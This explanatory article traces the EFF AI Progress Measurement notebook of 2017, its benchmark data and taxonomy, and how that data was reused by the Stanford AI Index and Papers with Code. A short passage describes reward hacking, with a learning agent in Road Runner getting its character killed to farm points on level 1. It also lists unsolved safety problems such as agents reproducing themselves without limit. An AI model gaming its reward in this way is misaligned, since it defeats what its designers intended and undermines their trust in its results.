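# The EFF AI Progress Measurement project and its influence on later AI progress trackers

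## What was the EFF project, and how long was it maintained?

The EFF AI Progress Measurement project was a public collection of published AI test results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American non-profit that campaigns for privacy and civil liberties in digital technology, launched it in June 2017. Its staff gathered scores from research papers and existing lists, dated each score, and charted progress on each test. They maintained the collection only during 2017, but its data remained in use afterward. The Stanford AI Index, a yearly report on the state of AI, reused part of the data, and Papers with Code, a website that listed research papers with their code and results, imported it.

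These tests are called benchmarks. Each is a fixed test, usually a dataset with a scoring rule, on which researchers compare AI systems. The best published result on a benchmark is the state of the art (SOTA). A leaderboard ranks the results on one benchmark, while a progress tracker, which is what EFF built, collects results over time on many. Trackers need many because a benchmark can become saturated, meaning that the top scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates one system from another. Its chart then goes flat whatever happens in the field. Researchers still typically track AI progress with benchmarks, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes. That paper, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks to estimate how fast AI is improving.

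### The launch and its question

Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser of EFF made the first version as a Jupyter notebook, a web document that mixes text and charts with the code that draws the charts. The notebook, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), also credits Yann Bayle, Owain Evans, Gennie Gebhart and Dustin Schwenk as contributors.

In *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, a notice on the technology site Slashdot dated 20 June 2017, Eckersley called the effort a "pilot project" and asked what the ratio of hype to real progress in AI was. In the launch post on its own site, which InformationWeek's *Calling All Machine Learning Researchers* credits to Eckersley and Gebhart, EFF asked which kinds of problems current techniques had solved well, which they were close to solving, and which remained exceptionally hard. EFF said that there was no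 good single place to look up the state of the art, and that a civil-liberties group needed this information to know which types of AI to start dealing with as matters of law, politics and technical safety before the problems arrived. Eckersley and Nasser expressly did not address when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities) would arrive.

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, funded the project. Its *Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2016) records a $199,000 grant, awarded in November 2016, for "preliminary work on policy-relevant questions" about AI progress, led by Eckersley. The grant description does not mention a notebook, but the notebook acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support.

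EFF put the data to its intended use within three months. On 6 September 2017 it submitted *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (Eckersley, Gillula and Williams, 2017) to a House of Lords committee on AI, citing the project as evidence that the field was advancing rapidly on a very wide range of problems. EFF also said there was "some possibility" of drastically transformative AI within 10 to 30 years. The benchmark data supports the first claim much more directly than the second, and EFF itself stressed that any forecast of the pace of progress was highly uncertain.

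### Problems, metrics and measurements

Eckersley and Nasser arranged the data in levels. The top level is the problem, meaning the ability to learn an important category of task, such as vision. A problem can have subproblems, which are simpler cases of it or steps towards it. Problems and subproblems have metrics, which are ways of scoring the task, usually with a particular test dataset, so most metrics are what other people call benchmarks. The bottom level is the measurement, which is the score one system got on one metric on one date.

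To follow a single entry down: the problem "Vision" has the subproblem "Image classification", which has the metric "Imagenet Image Recognition", a yearly contest in labelling photographs. One measurement under that metric has the date 13 October 2012, the system name AlexNet / SuperVision, the error 0.16422 (about 16.4%) and a link to the source. The table that Eckersley and Nasser compiled for this metric reads in full:

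| Date | System | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2010 | NEC UIUC | 0.28191 |
| 26 October 2011 | XRCE | 0.2577 |
| 13 October 2012 | AlexNet / SuperVision | 0.16422 |
| 14 November 2013 | Clarifai | 0.11743 |
| 18 August 2014 | VGG | 0.07405 |
| 10 April 2015 | "withdrawn" | 0.0458 |
| 10 December 2015 | MSRA | 0.03567 |
| 26 September 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 0.02991 |
| 21 July 2017 | SE-ResNet152 / WMW | 0.02251 |

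Progress slowed as the metric became saturated. The error fell by almost 12 percentage points between 2010 and 2012, but by about 1.3 points between the end of 2015 and the middle of 2017, when little error was left to remove. The notebook lists the metric as solved.

Some of the other tables, unlike this one, include results that did not set records. Eckersley and Nasser asked contributors to favour results at or near the best of their day, but also welcomed other notable systems, to give a sense of the whole field. The table for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, lists a system at 96.53% correct in February 2015 and one at 75.86% three months later. Readers have to work out the state of the art in such a table from the dates and scores.

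Problems also carry tags. Some tags name a subject, such as vision, language or safety. Three others compare the task with human ability, a standard that Eckersley and Nasser called "very arbitrary" but familiar:

- "agi" marks something that most capable humans can do, so that an AGI could do it too
- "super" marks something that only the very best humans, or human organisations, can do
- "verysuper" marks something that neither humans nor their organisations can do at present

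Choosing a tag sometimes took thought. The problem "Avoiding reward hacking" means building a system that does not collect its reward in ways its designers never intended. In the Atari game Road Runner, for example, a learning system may learn to get its character killed because staying on level 1 scores more points than moving to level 2. Eckersley and Nasser did not give this problem the "agi" tag, reasoning that humans themselves only partially resist reward hacking, and that addiction is one sign of this.

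A copy of the notebook from late July 2017 or later contains 57 problems, 129 metrics and 1,636 measurements, and marks 61 of the metrics as solved. Individual Atari 2600 games account for 58 of the 129 metrics and 46 of the 61 solved ones. Only six of the 41 metrics with the language tag are marked as solved. The totals reflect where researchers had published easily collected scores more than how far AI had come.

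Thirty-four of the 57 problems had no metric at all. This was partly deliberate. Eckersley and Nasser wanted the notebook to show where the field lacked tests, and expected that they would have to start proposing some. Safety is the clearest case. Eleven problems carried the safety tag, and ten of them had no metric, including:

- resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool a classifier
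- safe exploration, or learning that an action is catastrophic without ever trying it
- avoiding undesirable side effects
- preventing an autonomous agent from reproducing itself without limit

The eleventh was detecting pedestrians, bicycles and obstacles. It had five datasets, but the archived code still contains a to-do note about importing their results. So the part of the notebook closest to EFF's own concerns lists questions but contains no scores.

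### A collection of other people's collections

EFF ran no tests of its own, and it did not start from a blank page either. Eckersley and Nasser name eight earlier collections that inspired the notebook and whose data they merged into it:

- Rodrigo Benenson's "Are we there yet?", a website of computer-vision results
- measurements of AI progress that Jack Clark and Miles Brundage had gathered
- *Performance Trends in AI*, by Sarah Constantin
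- *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, by Katja Grace
- a record of how well chess programs have played over the years, from the Swedish Computer Chess Association
- Gabriel Synnaeve's "WER are We", a list of speech-recognition results (the name plays on word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the length of the correct one)
- a survey of visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about pictures, by Qi Wu and colleagues
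- Eric Yuan's comparison of reading-comprehension datasets

Where these sources had gaps, EFF's staff consulted the research papers. Their main addition was a common structure, with the same three levels and the same kind of dated entry for chess, speech and photographs.

Merging the sources was harder than it looks from the list. For Benenson's site they wrote a scraper, a program that copies data from web pages into a structured file, and then corrected its output by hand. The import was never finished, and the archived notebook still prints a list of results "not yet imported", including more than thirty scores on Pascal VOC, a family of object-detection benchmarks. A second scraper read tables of Atari results that somebody first had to cut and paste from the papers. The 2017 copy has separate metrics called "Pit Fall" and "Pitfall!" for the same Atari game, and it counts a misspelt "languge"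 tag separately from "language". These errors matter little to a reader looking at one chart, but they slightly distort the totals, and a program that imported the file would import the duplicates too.

### How EFF meant to keep it up to date

People had to enter new results by hand. The notebook was stored in a repository on GitHub, a shared set of files with a record of every change, and outsiders could send in a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer must accept. At first, a contributor had to install the notebook software and several code libraries, copy the repository, and change a setting so that two people's edits would not conflict. The archived version is easier to edit because each table of results has a link beside it that opens the data in GitHub's online editor, though the graphs never got one.

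At least one outside researcher seems to have added his own field to the project. The music section, on telling instrumental tracks from songs, uses a database from a 2017 paper by Bayle, one of the four contributors. But EFF did most of the work. Eckersley and Nasser explained in the project's FAQ that some datasets were missing because there were "a tiny number of us and this is a large task". They hoped the notebook would become a self-sustaining community effort backed by a coalition of organisations. They mentioned useful discussions with people at OpenAI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, but no commitment from either to take over the data entry.

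The notebook includes its own upkeep among the tasks AI had yet to learn. Under the problem of extracting numerical results from scientific papers, it lists a metric called "Automatically find new relevant ML results on arXiv" (arXiv is the server where most machine-learning researchers post their papers). The metric has a question mark instead of a "solved" or "not solved" mark.

Contributors had to be careful with dates because researchers often revise a paper after posting it, sometimes with better scores. Entering an improved score under the date of the first version makes progress appear to have come earlier than it did. Eckersley and Nasser therefore told contributors to pair the first date with the first score, and to cite the exact version of the paper so that others could see that someone had checked. They admitted that they had not been careful about this for their first 100 or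 so measurements, roughly 6% of the total in the 2017 copy.

Some other dates are plainly approximate. In the table for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, every result from 2002 to 2009 is dated 1 July, which is almost certainly a placeholder for an unknown date that year. This matters little on a chart that covers a decade, but it makes any estimate of the number of months between two records unreliable.

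### When the updates stopped

EFF later wrote at the top of the notebook that the project "was active during 2017 and hasn't been updated since then", and that the page remains for historical interest only. The project was therefore active for at most a little over six months after its public launch on 20 June, and the traces of activity cover less time. The last ImageNet result is dated 21 July 2017, and the suggested citation at the foot of the notebook gives an access date of 9 September 2017, so somebody was probably still editing the text in September.

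The code was updated more recently than the data. SourcePulse's *AI-metrics*, an entry in a catalogue of GitHub projects, put the last commit (a saved change to the repository) at "5 years ago" as of May 2026, so in about 2021. That does not contradict EFF's notice, because a commit can be any change, including a small repair. The 2017 copy of the notebook ran on Python 2, and the archived copy includes a correction that the data export needs under Python 3. It is unclear whether this was the 2021 change, but a fix like it would keep the file usable without adding new results.

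EFF gave no reason for stopping the updates, which by its own account ended in 2017. Peter Eckersley left EFF in 2018, according to EFF's *Peter Eckersley*, and on 10 September 2018 the Partnership on AI (2018), a body that brings together companies and non-profits, announced him as its first Director of Research. He remained interested in the subject, and that October he discussed his measurements of AI progress on the Rationally Speaking podcast, in *Tough choices on privacy and artificial intelligence* (2018). His departure might help to explain why nobody revived the notebook, but it is a poor explanation for why the updates stopped, since they stopped before he left.

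### The export and the licence

In 2017, Eckersley and Nasser exported all the data to a single file, progress.json, which made it easy to reuse later. JSON is a plain-text format that nearly any program can read. Like the notebook, the file groups measurements by metric and metrics by problem. A later project could download the whole collection instead of scraping tables off a web page. Eckersley and Nasser warned that this was "not yet a stable API", meaning the file's layout might change and break any program that relied on it.

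They also set out the terms for reusing the notebook. They described much of it as "uncopyrightable data", since nobody owns the fact that a system scored 96.53% on a test. They released the copyrightable parts written by EFF and other contributors under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 licence (CC BY-SA), which lets anyone copy and adapt the material, even commercially, as long as they credit the source and publish their adaptations under the same terms. The source code is also available under the GNU General Public License, a standard open-source licence. Other parties kept the rights to their illustrations and text, so a successor could freely reuse the scores and EFF's taxonomy, but not the sample pictures.

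## What did the Stanford AI Index take from it?

The Stanford AI Index took the data for one chart, on how well software transcribes telephone calls, from the EFF project. The Index's first report, published in November 2017, lists EFF among its data providers and thanks Peter Eckersley, but its methodology appendix names EFF's metrics as a source only for that chart.

### How the speech scores reached the Index

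Switchboard is a collection of recorded phone conversations in English. Speech researchers usually test their Switchboard systems on Hub5'00, a set of calls from an evaluation held in 2000, and publish the scores in separate papers. Gabriel Synnaeve copied many of these scores into his list *WER are we*. EFF merged that list into the notebook, and the Index took its data from EFF.

The entries that came from Synnaeve are easy to pick out in the notebook, although they aren't labeled. In the 2017 copy, Eckersley and Nasser list 28 results for this test. Thirteen have the same error rates as rows in Synnaeve's list and nearly the same descriptions, including asides about what a system would have scored with less training data. All thirteen are dated the 23rd of a month, and none of the other fifteen is. Synnaeve gives only a month or a year, so the 23rd must be a placeholder.

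An early README for the repository credits EFF's other merged sources but not Synnaeve, so his entries were probably added to results that EFF's staff had already collected. This would explain why some results appear twice. For example, the Deep Speech system is listed with an error of 12.6% on 7 December 2014 and again, under a different description, on 23 December.

The duplicates do not affect the state of the art, since a repeated score cannot beat itself. Nine of the 28 results set a record within EFF's table. The Index plotted word accuracy, which it calculated as 1 minus the word error rate (WER), and the same conversion gives the last column here:

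| Date in EFF's table | System (EFF's label, shortened) | In Synnaeve's list? | WER | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2011 | CD-DNN | no | 16.1% | 83.9% |
| 23 August 2013 | CNN | yes | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| 23 August 2014 | CNN + 1 non-conv layer | yes | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| 21 May 2015 | IBM 2015 | no | 8.0% | 92.0% |
| 27 April 2016 | IBM 2016 | no | 6.9% | 93.1% |
| 23 June 2016 | RNN + VGG + LSTM | yes | 6.6% | 93.4% |
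| 23 September 2016 | VGG/Resnet/LACE/BiLSTM | yes | 6.3% | 93.7% |
| 17 December 2016 | Microsoft 2016b | no | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 23 March 2017 | ResNet + BiLSTMs | yes | 5.5% | 94.5% |

EFF added two IBM entries to Synnaeve's list. In his list alone, the record stays at 10.4% from August 2014 until June 2016, then drops to 6.6%. The IBM entries show that much of that improvement had already happened by May 2015.

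"Accuracy" is a slightly loose word for 1 minus WER, because WER also counts words that the system adds. If a system transcribes 100 spoken words and gets three wrong, leaves one out and adds one, its five errors give a WER of 5% and an accuracy of 95%, even though it got 96 of the 100 words right. A system that adds enough words can have a WER above 100% and so a negative accuracy. At the error rates in the table, the difference between 1 minus WER and the share of words the system got right is small, and the conversion has the advantage that a rising line means progress.

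The Index set its human level at a WER of 5.1%, or 94.9% accuracy. The best system in the 2017 copy of EFF's table was 0.4 percentage points less accurate, so it would make about 55 errors in 1,000 words of phone conversation, compared with about 51 for the human transcriber.

The news site Tech Monitor reported that the Index's chart showed the best system at 95%, "neck-and-neck with human ability". This could be the 94.5% rounded up. It could also be Microsoft's later result from August 2017, a WER of 5.1%, which is exactly the human level the Index used. EFF's staff may have added Microsoft's score before the Index copied the data.

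### How far to trust the chart

The Index warned its readers that the human figure was in dispute. Microsoft first announced in October 2016 that its software matched people at transcribing these calls, and EFF's 5.8% entry cites the paper that made the claim, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. Researchers at IBM and the crowdsourcing company Appen then found that people were more accurate than Microsoft had said. *Do We Need a Speedometer for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a news article about the EFF and Index projects reposted by Strategic Study India, reports that Microsoft had to cut its error rate by a further 12% before it claimed parity again. That matches a drop from 5.8% to 5.1%.

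So the date on which machines caught up with people shifts by about ten months depending on which measurement of human performance one accepts. By then the systems were improving by fractions of a point at a time, so a small change in the human baseline makes a large difference to the date.

The Index also warned about overfitting. Researchers had worked on the same test for years and may have tuned their systems to its peculiarities in ways that would not help with other recordings. Later work gives this worry some support. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues tested three commercial speech-recognition systems on a public benchmark of phone calls and on their own recordings of spontaneous conversations. The error rates were significantly higher than the best published ones. The commercial products were not the research systems that had set the records,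 so this is not a clean test of overfitting. But it would have been too optimistic to conclude from the Index's chart that software could transcribe ordinary conversation with 95% accuracy.

Switchboard's reference transcripts also contained errors. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) corrected the transcripts and changed the official scoring method. With both changes, the record for a research system fell to 2.3%, and even commercial systems could score below 5%. Some of the errors counted in older results were therefore faults in the test or its scoring. EFF and the Index had no practical way to catch this, since they copied scores from papers and did not run the systems themselves. A gap of 0.4 points between software and people is too small to mean much on a test with faults of this size.

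### The charts that EFF did not supply

The Index used other sources for several charts that EFF could have supplied data for. Both the Index and EFF's notebook covered image classification, visual question answering, translation and the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a reading-comprehension test. The Index took its translation scores from EuroMatrix, a separate collection, although the 2017 copy of the notebook had nine scores for translating English into French and six for English into German. It built its other technical charts from official leaderboards or its own literature reviews.

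The Index did not explain this choice, but it makes sense. An official leaderboard kept by a benchmark's organisers is closer to the original results than EFF's copy and usually more up to date. The Switchboard scores, however, were scattered across many papers from competing companies and universities. EFF and Synnaeve had already gathered them, so using their collection here could save the Index the most time.

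A benchmark's presence in both projects is therefore not evidence that the AI Index reused the EFF's work. ImageNet, for example, was the most closely watched benchmark in the field, and any tracker that began in 2017 would have included it.

### Later editions

The Index could have made little use of EFF's data after the first report. AI Index (2018) set out to update the previous year's metrics. It might have kept some old data points from EFF, but EFF had stopped adding results, so any newer score had to come from somewhere else.

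AI Index (2019) took its ImageNet scores from published papers, using results on the 2012 validation set, a fixed set of photographs that researchers could keep testing on after the yearly contest ended in 2017. EFF's ImageNet table consists almost entirely of results from the contest itself, so the 2019 chart is a different series rather than an extension of EFF's.

The speech section of the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* covers two benchmarks, LibriSpeech, which uses audiobook recordings, and VoxCeleb, which tests whether software can recognise who is speaking. EFF also had a LibriSpeech table, but its newest entry is from September 2016, with a word error rate of 4.28% on the easier half of the test. By May 2020, the best result in Synnaeve's list, which he and others had kept up to date, was 1.9%. EFF's numbers could still have supplied the early part of a LibriSpeech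 chart, but not the recent results that readers in 2021 would have cared about.

Meanwhile, the Index collected more of its own data. The 2019 report had three times as many datasets as the 2018 report, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), a web page that also describes later editions. The 2022 report had more self-collected data than any previous edition.

Later editions have also drawn on Papers with Code and Epoch AI. Papers with Code had imported EFF's results, so a number from EFF's notebook could have reached a later Index report that way. But Papers with Code also held many results unrelated to EFF, so the Index's use of it does not show that the Index indirectly reused EFF's data. To show that, one would have to trace a particular score through both collections, as one can for Switchboard.

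### An annual report and an open notebook

The Index and the notebook had much the same raw material in 2017, but they were set up very differently. The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term project at Stanford with its own endowment. The Index had a steering committee and sponsors, and it published an edited report once a year. EFF had a small staff, and its notebook was open to changes at any time.

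The notebook's design allows faster updates and corrections than an annual report does. A researcher who spotted a wrong date could fix it the same afternoon, if a maintainer was there to accept the change. A mistake in an annual report remains at least until the next edition, and a record set a week after publication won't appear for a year.

But the Index had a publication date. In the summer of 2017, Ray Perrault, a researcher at the non-profit laboratory SRI International and one of the Index's leaders, was already telling reporters that the first report would appear by the end of the year. Somebody then had to find the data, and look for another source if one was no longer available. EFF's notebook had no deadline, so it could go a month, and then a year, without a new result.

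The Index was also much broader than EFF's project, which tracked only how well systems performed particular tasks. Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* counts at least 18 measures in the first report, covering universities, industry, open-source software and public interest as well as technical performance. This breadth gave the Index more to offer people who did not follow machine learning, and meant the report did not depend entirely on benchmark scores.

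### Would the measurements help policymakers?

EFF started its project to foresee legal and political problems. People already disagreed about whether benchmark charts were useful for this before the Index published anything.

Perrault argued for measuring AI progress because there was "so much craziness out there about where AI is going". In the article that Strategic Study India reposted, he expected researchers and funding agencies to use the Index to see which areas of AI had momentum and which needed support or new ideas. Banks and consulting firms had already called him to better understand what was real.

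Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who had recently proposed a roadmap of AI policy issues, said of such measures for government, "I'm not sure how useful it'll be." He thought decision-makers needed a high-level understanding of the technology and a strong sense of values more than granular measures of progress.

Perrault's examples do not really answer this, because a regulator makes different decisions from a bank or a funding agency. Eckersley came closer, arguing that trackers would become more useful with time and that a debate about job losses, for example, could draw on data about how quickly software was learning the core tasks of particular workers. He also said that EFF's data had helped convince him that AI safety and security was a relevant and perhaps urgent field. Since the notebook had no safety scores, the data can only have done so indirectly, by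 showing how fast systems were improving in general.

The Switchboard chart gives some support to both Calo and Eckersley. A legislator worried about surveillance would want to know that software could transcribe clear phone calls about as well as a person, because this makes it cheap to turn huge numbers of calls into searchable text. The chart provides useful advance warning of this, with a date that a general understanding of AI would not have supplied. But the legislator would need only a rough date, and the chart doesn't help decide who should be allowed to transcribe calls.

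The Index added its own caution that tracking only well-defined benchmarks may overstate progress. Researchers tend to build a benchmark for a task once they can define success clearly and have some hope of improving on it. Tasks that are too vague or too hard to score are left out, so the charts mostly show areas where AI is doing well. EFF's list of problems without metrics was a partial remedy, but the Index's documented borrowing from the EFF notebook was from a task with a clear score and six years of rapid improvement.

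## How did its data enter Papers with Code, and what happened to it there?

Papers with Code used a program to convert the results in EFF's notebook to its own format and import them. Some of the site's first tables came from results that other people had already collected. On the site, which Robert Stojnic helped create, a reader could look up a task, see which system had the best score and often download its code.

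### The importer

The program is part of sota-extractor, a repository that the Papers with Code team created on 7 December 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms' *sota-extractor*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source projects. It was a small piece of work. Ecosyste.ms counts 90 commits by seven people. Stojnic, in *Automatic SOTA (state-of-the-art) extraction*, the documentation for the package, listed six sources:

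| Source | Contents | Licence he listed |
|---|---|---|
| NLP-progress | hand-collected results on language tasks | MIT |
| EFF | the notebook's results | CC BY-SA 4.0 |
| SQuAD | the official reading-comprehension leaderboard | CC BY-SA 4.0 |
| RedditSota | the best method for tasks across machine learning | Apache 2.0 |
| SNLI | results on judging whether one sentence follows from another | CC BY-SA |
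| Cityscapes | results on labelling the pixels of street scenes | none |

EFF's data had its own converter, which anyone could run with the command "python -m scrapers.eff". Stojnic described "converting" EFF's content but "scraping" most of the other sources, probably because EFF had already exported its data to a structured file. He called EFF's notebook a "great report" on a small number of tasks.

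He designed the converters so that people could run them again to get the latest data. That made sense for SQuAD, whose organisers were still adding results. EFF's notebook had almost stopped changing by the time the repository existed, so running its converter again would have produced little or nothing new. The archived notebook, *AI Progress Measurement (Archived)* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), has a CIFAR-10 result dated 10 February 2018, so at least one score seems to have been added after 2017, the year in which EFF says the project was active.

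The source licences allowed Stojnic to release all the combined data under CC BY-SA 4.0, as EFF's ShareAlike terms required. The MIT and Apache licences are more permissive, and let others include the material in a collection with stricter terms if they keep the required notices. A ban on commercial use would have conflicted with EFF's licence. Papers with Code may not have needed permission to copy bare scores, which EFF regarded as uncopyrightable, but with the licence it did not have to separate the facts from EFF's own writing.

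### Converting one score

The importer's format has levels much like EFF's. A Task can contain subtasks and Datasets, a Dataset has a Sota object (its results table), and each row of that table is a SotaRow. EFF's problems correspond to Tasks and its measurements to SotaRows. EFF's metrics have to be split, because each one combines a test with a way of scoring it, while the importer puts the test in the Dataset and the name of the score in the Sota object.

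Take a real entry from the notebook, a score of 18.5 on the Atari basketball game Double Dunk. Under Stojnic's format it would convert like this:

| In EFF's notebook | In the importer's format | Value |
|---|---|---|
| problem | Task: task | Atari Games (the name on Papers with Code) |
| metric, the test | Dataset: dataset | Atari 2600 Double Dunk |
| metric, the scale | Sota: metrics | Score ("Raw Score" in the notebook) |
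| measurement, algorithm | SotaRow: model_name | Prior noop |
| measurement, paper | SotaRow: paper_title | Prioritized Experience Replay |
| measurement, date | SotaRow: paper_date | 6 January 2016 |
| measurement, score | SotaRow: metrics | 18.5 |

A SotaRow can also store links to code and trained models. These links were central to Papers with Code, but EFF did not collect them systematically.

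The label "Prior noop" combines the learning method, "Prior", with the test condition, "noop", in which each game starts with a random number of moves where the system does nothing. The notebook also lists "Prior hs", which scored 16.0. The "hs" stands for human starts, where each test game began from a position a human player had reached. Neither format has a separate field for test conditions, so the two results look like two different systems. Most rows that people later added to Papers with Code have no such suffix, so a reader can't tell from the table which kind of start they used.

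### What the format had no room for

The importer's format has no field for three of EFF's additions to the raw scores: the tags comparing a task with human ability, the mark for a solved metric, and the target score for human-level performance. Somebody could have written them into the free-text description of a task or dataset, but a program could not have relied on finding them there. Somebody could also have entered a human score as a row, as though "human" were another model. These additions were some of the most useful parts for EFF's purpose, but a researcher looking for the best available model would need them much less.

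The format allows a Task with no Datasets, so EFF's 34 problems without a metric could in principle have entered Papers with Code as names alone. But they would have had no leaderboards, and nothing would have marked the safety problems as a group.

Some citations also disappeared. For many Atari results, Eckersley and Nasser credited both the paper that reported the score and the one that introduced the method. Their entry for "DQN noop", for example, cites a 2015 paper on Double Q-learning for the score and an earlier paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, for the algorithm. A SotaRow has only one primary paper. The archived leaderboard *Atari Games on Atari 2600 Double Dunk* on Papers With Code 2, a later site's copy of the Papers with Code data, cites only the Double Q-learning paper for this result, so a reader who doesn't know the history could easily credit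 the wrong researchers with the method.

### One table, before and after

All 20 results in EFF's Double Dunk table appear among the 43 rows of the archived leaderboard. Nineteen have the same label and score. The other has the same score, -13.1, but EFF's label "Best linear" became "Best Learner". Labels such as "ES FF (1 hour) noop" are too unusual for two people to have invented independently. The matching labels and the documented converter make it very likely that these rows came from EFF.

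The dates were less well preserved. Of the 20, ten are unchanged, eight are earlier than EFF's, and two are missing. The date for the score of 18.5 changed from 6 January 2016 to 18 November 2015. The dates seem to have changed because the importer's format gives each paper a single date, whereas EFF dated each score. EFF dated "DQN hs" 22 September 2015 and "DDQN (tuned) hs" 8 December 2015, although both scores come from the Double Q-learning paper. In the archived table, both have the September date. The second score probably first appeared in a revision of the paper. If so, Papers with Code reintroduced the error that Eckersley and Nasser had warned their contributors about, and made some progress look several weeks older than it was.

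The margin of error was also lost. EFF recorded one early system, "Nature DQN", at -18.1 ± 2.0, but the archived row has only -18.1. This matters a little on this table because SARSA, at -16, is ahead by about two points, roughly the size of the missing margin.

Of the 23 rows that did not come from EFF, 17 are for work published after EFF's newest Double Dunk entry. The other six fill gaps in EFF's coverage. One of them changes the whole history by giving a search method called UCT a score of 24 in July 2012. UCT tries out possible moves in a copy of the game before choosing one, while the systems in EFF's table had to learn to play without that help. EFF had taken "Best linear" from the same paper but left UCT out.

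In EFF's table, the best score rises from -16 in 2012 to 18.5 in 2016. On the archived leaderboard, the best score is already 24 in July 2012 and never rises. Both tables report their scores accurately. EFF's better shows how fast systems were learning to play the game, because its scores are more comparable with one another. The archived leaderboard is more complete and shows that learning systems had caught up with search by 2022. Its top eight scores are all between 23.7 and 24, so the benchmark is saturated.

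All 20 of EFF's scores for Tennis also appear in *Atari Games on Atari 2600 Tennis* on OpenCodePapers, another copy of the old tables. Again, only "Best linear" has a new name.

### Why there is no total

Nobody can reliably count EFF's rows from the format alone. A Task has an optional link to its original source, but a SotaRow has no field for the collection it came from. Its link to the research paper would be the same whether the row came from EFF, another tracker or a reader who typed it in.

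Later edits make it even harder to tell which rows came from EFF. "Best Learner" is still recognisable because its score did not change. If someone had renamed the row and also corrected the score, it could not be matched. It is also unclear whether a row should still count as EFF's once someone has replaced its date, paper and label.

Duplicates can also raise the number of rows. The notebook gives the system TRPO-hash a score of 34 on the game Freeway. Papers With Code 2 lists that result under both "Atari Games" and "Video Games", so a single EFF measurement may now occupy two rows. (The score was still the joint best in the archive nearly nine years after the paper.) The 2017 copy of the notebook contains 1,636 measurements, which is roughly how much there was to import, but the number of surviving rows could be lower or higher.

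The published data also credits EFF only indirectly. Ecosyste.ms' *Papers with code datasets* reproduces the instructions for downloading the full Papers with Code dataset, which say that part of the data comes from the sources in the sota-extractor documentation. A reader has to follow that reference to find EFF's name. The reference shows that Papers with Code reused EFF's data, but not which scores it reused.

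### Growth, and a change of owner

EFF's contribution soon became a small part of the site. In a blog post quoted in Coursera's *Papers with Code*, Stojnic gave early figures of more than 18,000 papers, 1,500 leaderboards and over 1,000 tasks. EFF's notebook had 129 metrics, so even if each had become a leaderboard, they would have made up less than 9% of the site's leaderboards.

Much of the growth came from readers, who could add and correct results on the website. This was easier than sending EFF a pull request, and authors had a good reason to do it because a new record brought attention to their paper. Open editing also allowed mistakes, such as the Double Dunk table listing a system called GDI-H3 twice, with the same score from the same paper.

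Stojnic had planned from the start to extract tasks, datasets and results from papers automatically. In 2020 Marcin Kardas, Stojnic and other colleagues published AxCell, a machine-learning system for doing this. It picks out the tables in a paper that report results, works out what each cell contains, such as a model's name, a dataset or a score, and matches the scores to leaderboards. They presented it as a tool for semi-automatic extraction, in which the software proposes entries and a person still decides whether to accept them. By reducing the typing, it partly achieved the automatic upkeep that EFF had listed as an open task for AI.

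By then Facebook, now Meta, owned Papers with Code, which it had acquired in late 2019. In a Hacker News thread (2026), a commenter who said he had made the acquisition and then managed the team wrote that Meta abandoned the original mission and "let the original community resource rot". This is one person's account, and he gave no dates. The decline was probably gradual, because someone added a May 2023 paper to the Double Dunk table that month or later.

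### The closure and the surviving copies

Papers with Code closed in late July 2025. CSPaper, a forum for computer-science researchers, reported that users first noticed on 26 July that the site's address redirected to GitHub, with no prior announcement. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* puts the closure at 24 or 25 July. CodeSOTA offers its own leaderboards as a replacement, so it isn't neutral about what people should use now, but its date is within two days of CSPaper's.

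The Papers with Code address later led to Trending Papers, a page on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Coursera describes the page as a feed of popular AI papers with links to their code. It helps people find new work, but it does not replace a table of results going back to 2012.

The old results survived because Papers with Code had regularly published them as downloadable files under a licence that let anyone republish them. One of the five files contained all the evaluation tables, in the sota-extractor format. Papers With Code 2 credits its data to an archive of the original site, so EFF's Atari scores are still on public leaderboards, even though EFF and Papers with Code stopped maintaining them.

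### The 2026 revival

In June 2026, Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, announced a new version of Papers with Code, hosted at a new address, paperswithcode.co. He posted the announcement, *Reviving Papers with Code*, on Hacker News as nielz_r. He uses AI agents to read papers and generate leaderboards, and at the time of the announcement he was checking the results himself.

Its coverage was still narrow. Rogge had processed only influential papers that he already knew to be state of the art, including recent Qwen language models, the object detector RF-DETR and the entries on an existing speech-recognition leaderboard. This made errors easier to catch, but the agents had not yet attempted the harder task of finding important results on their own. Readers could also submit papers, and one commenter reported that adding a medical preprint was very straightforward.

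Rogge had experience dividing work between software and people. In his talk *How I automate my own job at Hugging Face using agents* (Rogge, 2026), he compared a fixed workflow, in which a language model finds papers and opens GitHub issues to contact their authors, with a more autonomous agent that handles the follow-up. The manual check matters more here because a wrong score on a leaderboard is harder to notice than a clumsy message to an author, who can reply.

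The new site also has reports on the harnesses used in coding benchmarks, meaning the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it through the test. The choice of harness can change a model's score, just as the way a game started could change an Atari system's score. Reporting these test conditions separately is better than including them only in a label like "Prior noop".

In his announcement, Rogge described leaderboards that the agents built from recent papers. He did not mention importing the old tables, so there is no evidence that EFF's data is part of the revived site.

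## How do NLP-progress and Epoch AI differ from it, and what keeps a tracker alive?

NLP-progress and Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub serve much the same purpose as EFF's notebook, but there is no evidence that either took data from it, so they are useful here as comparisons rather than as further cases of reuse.

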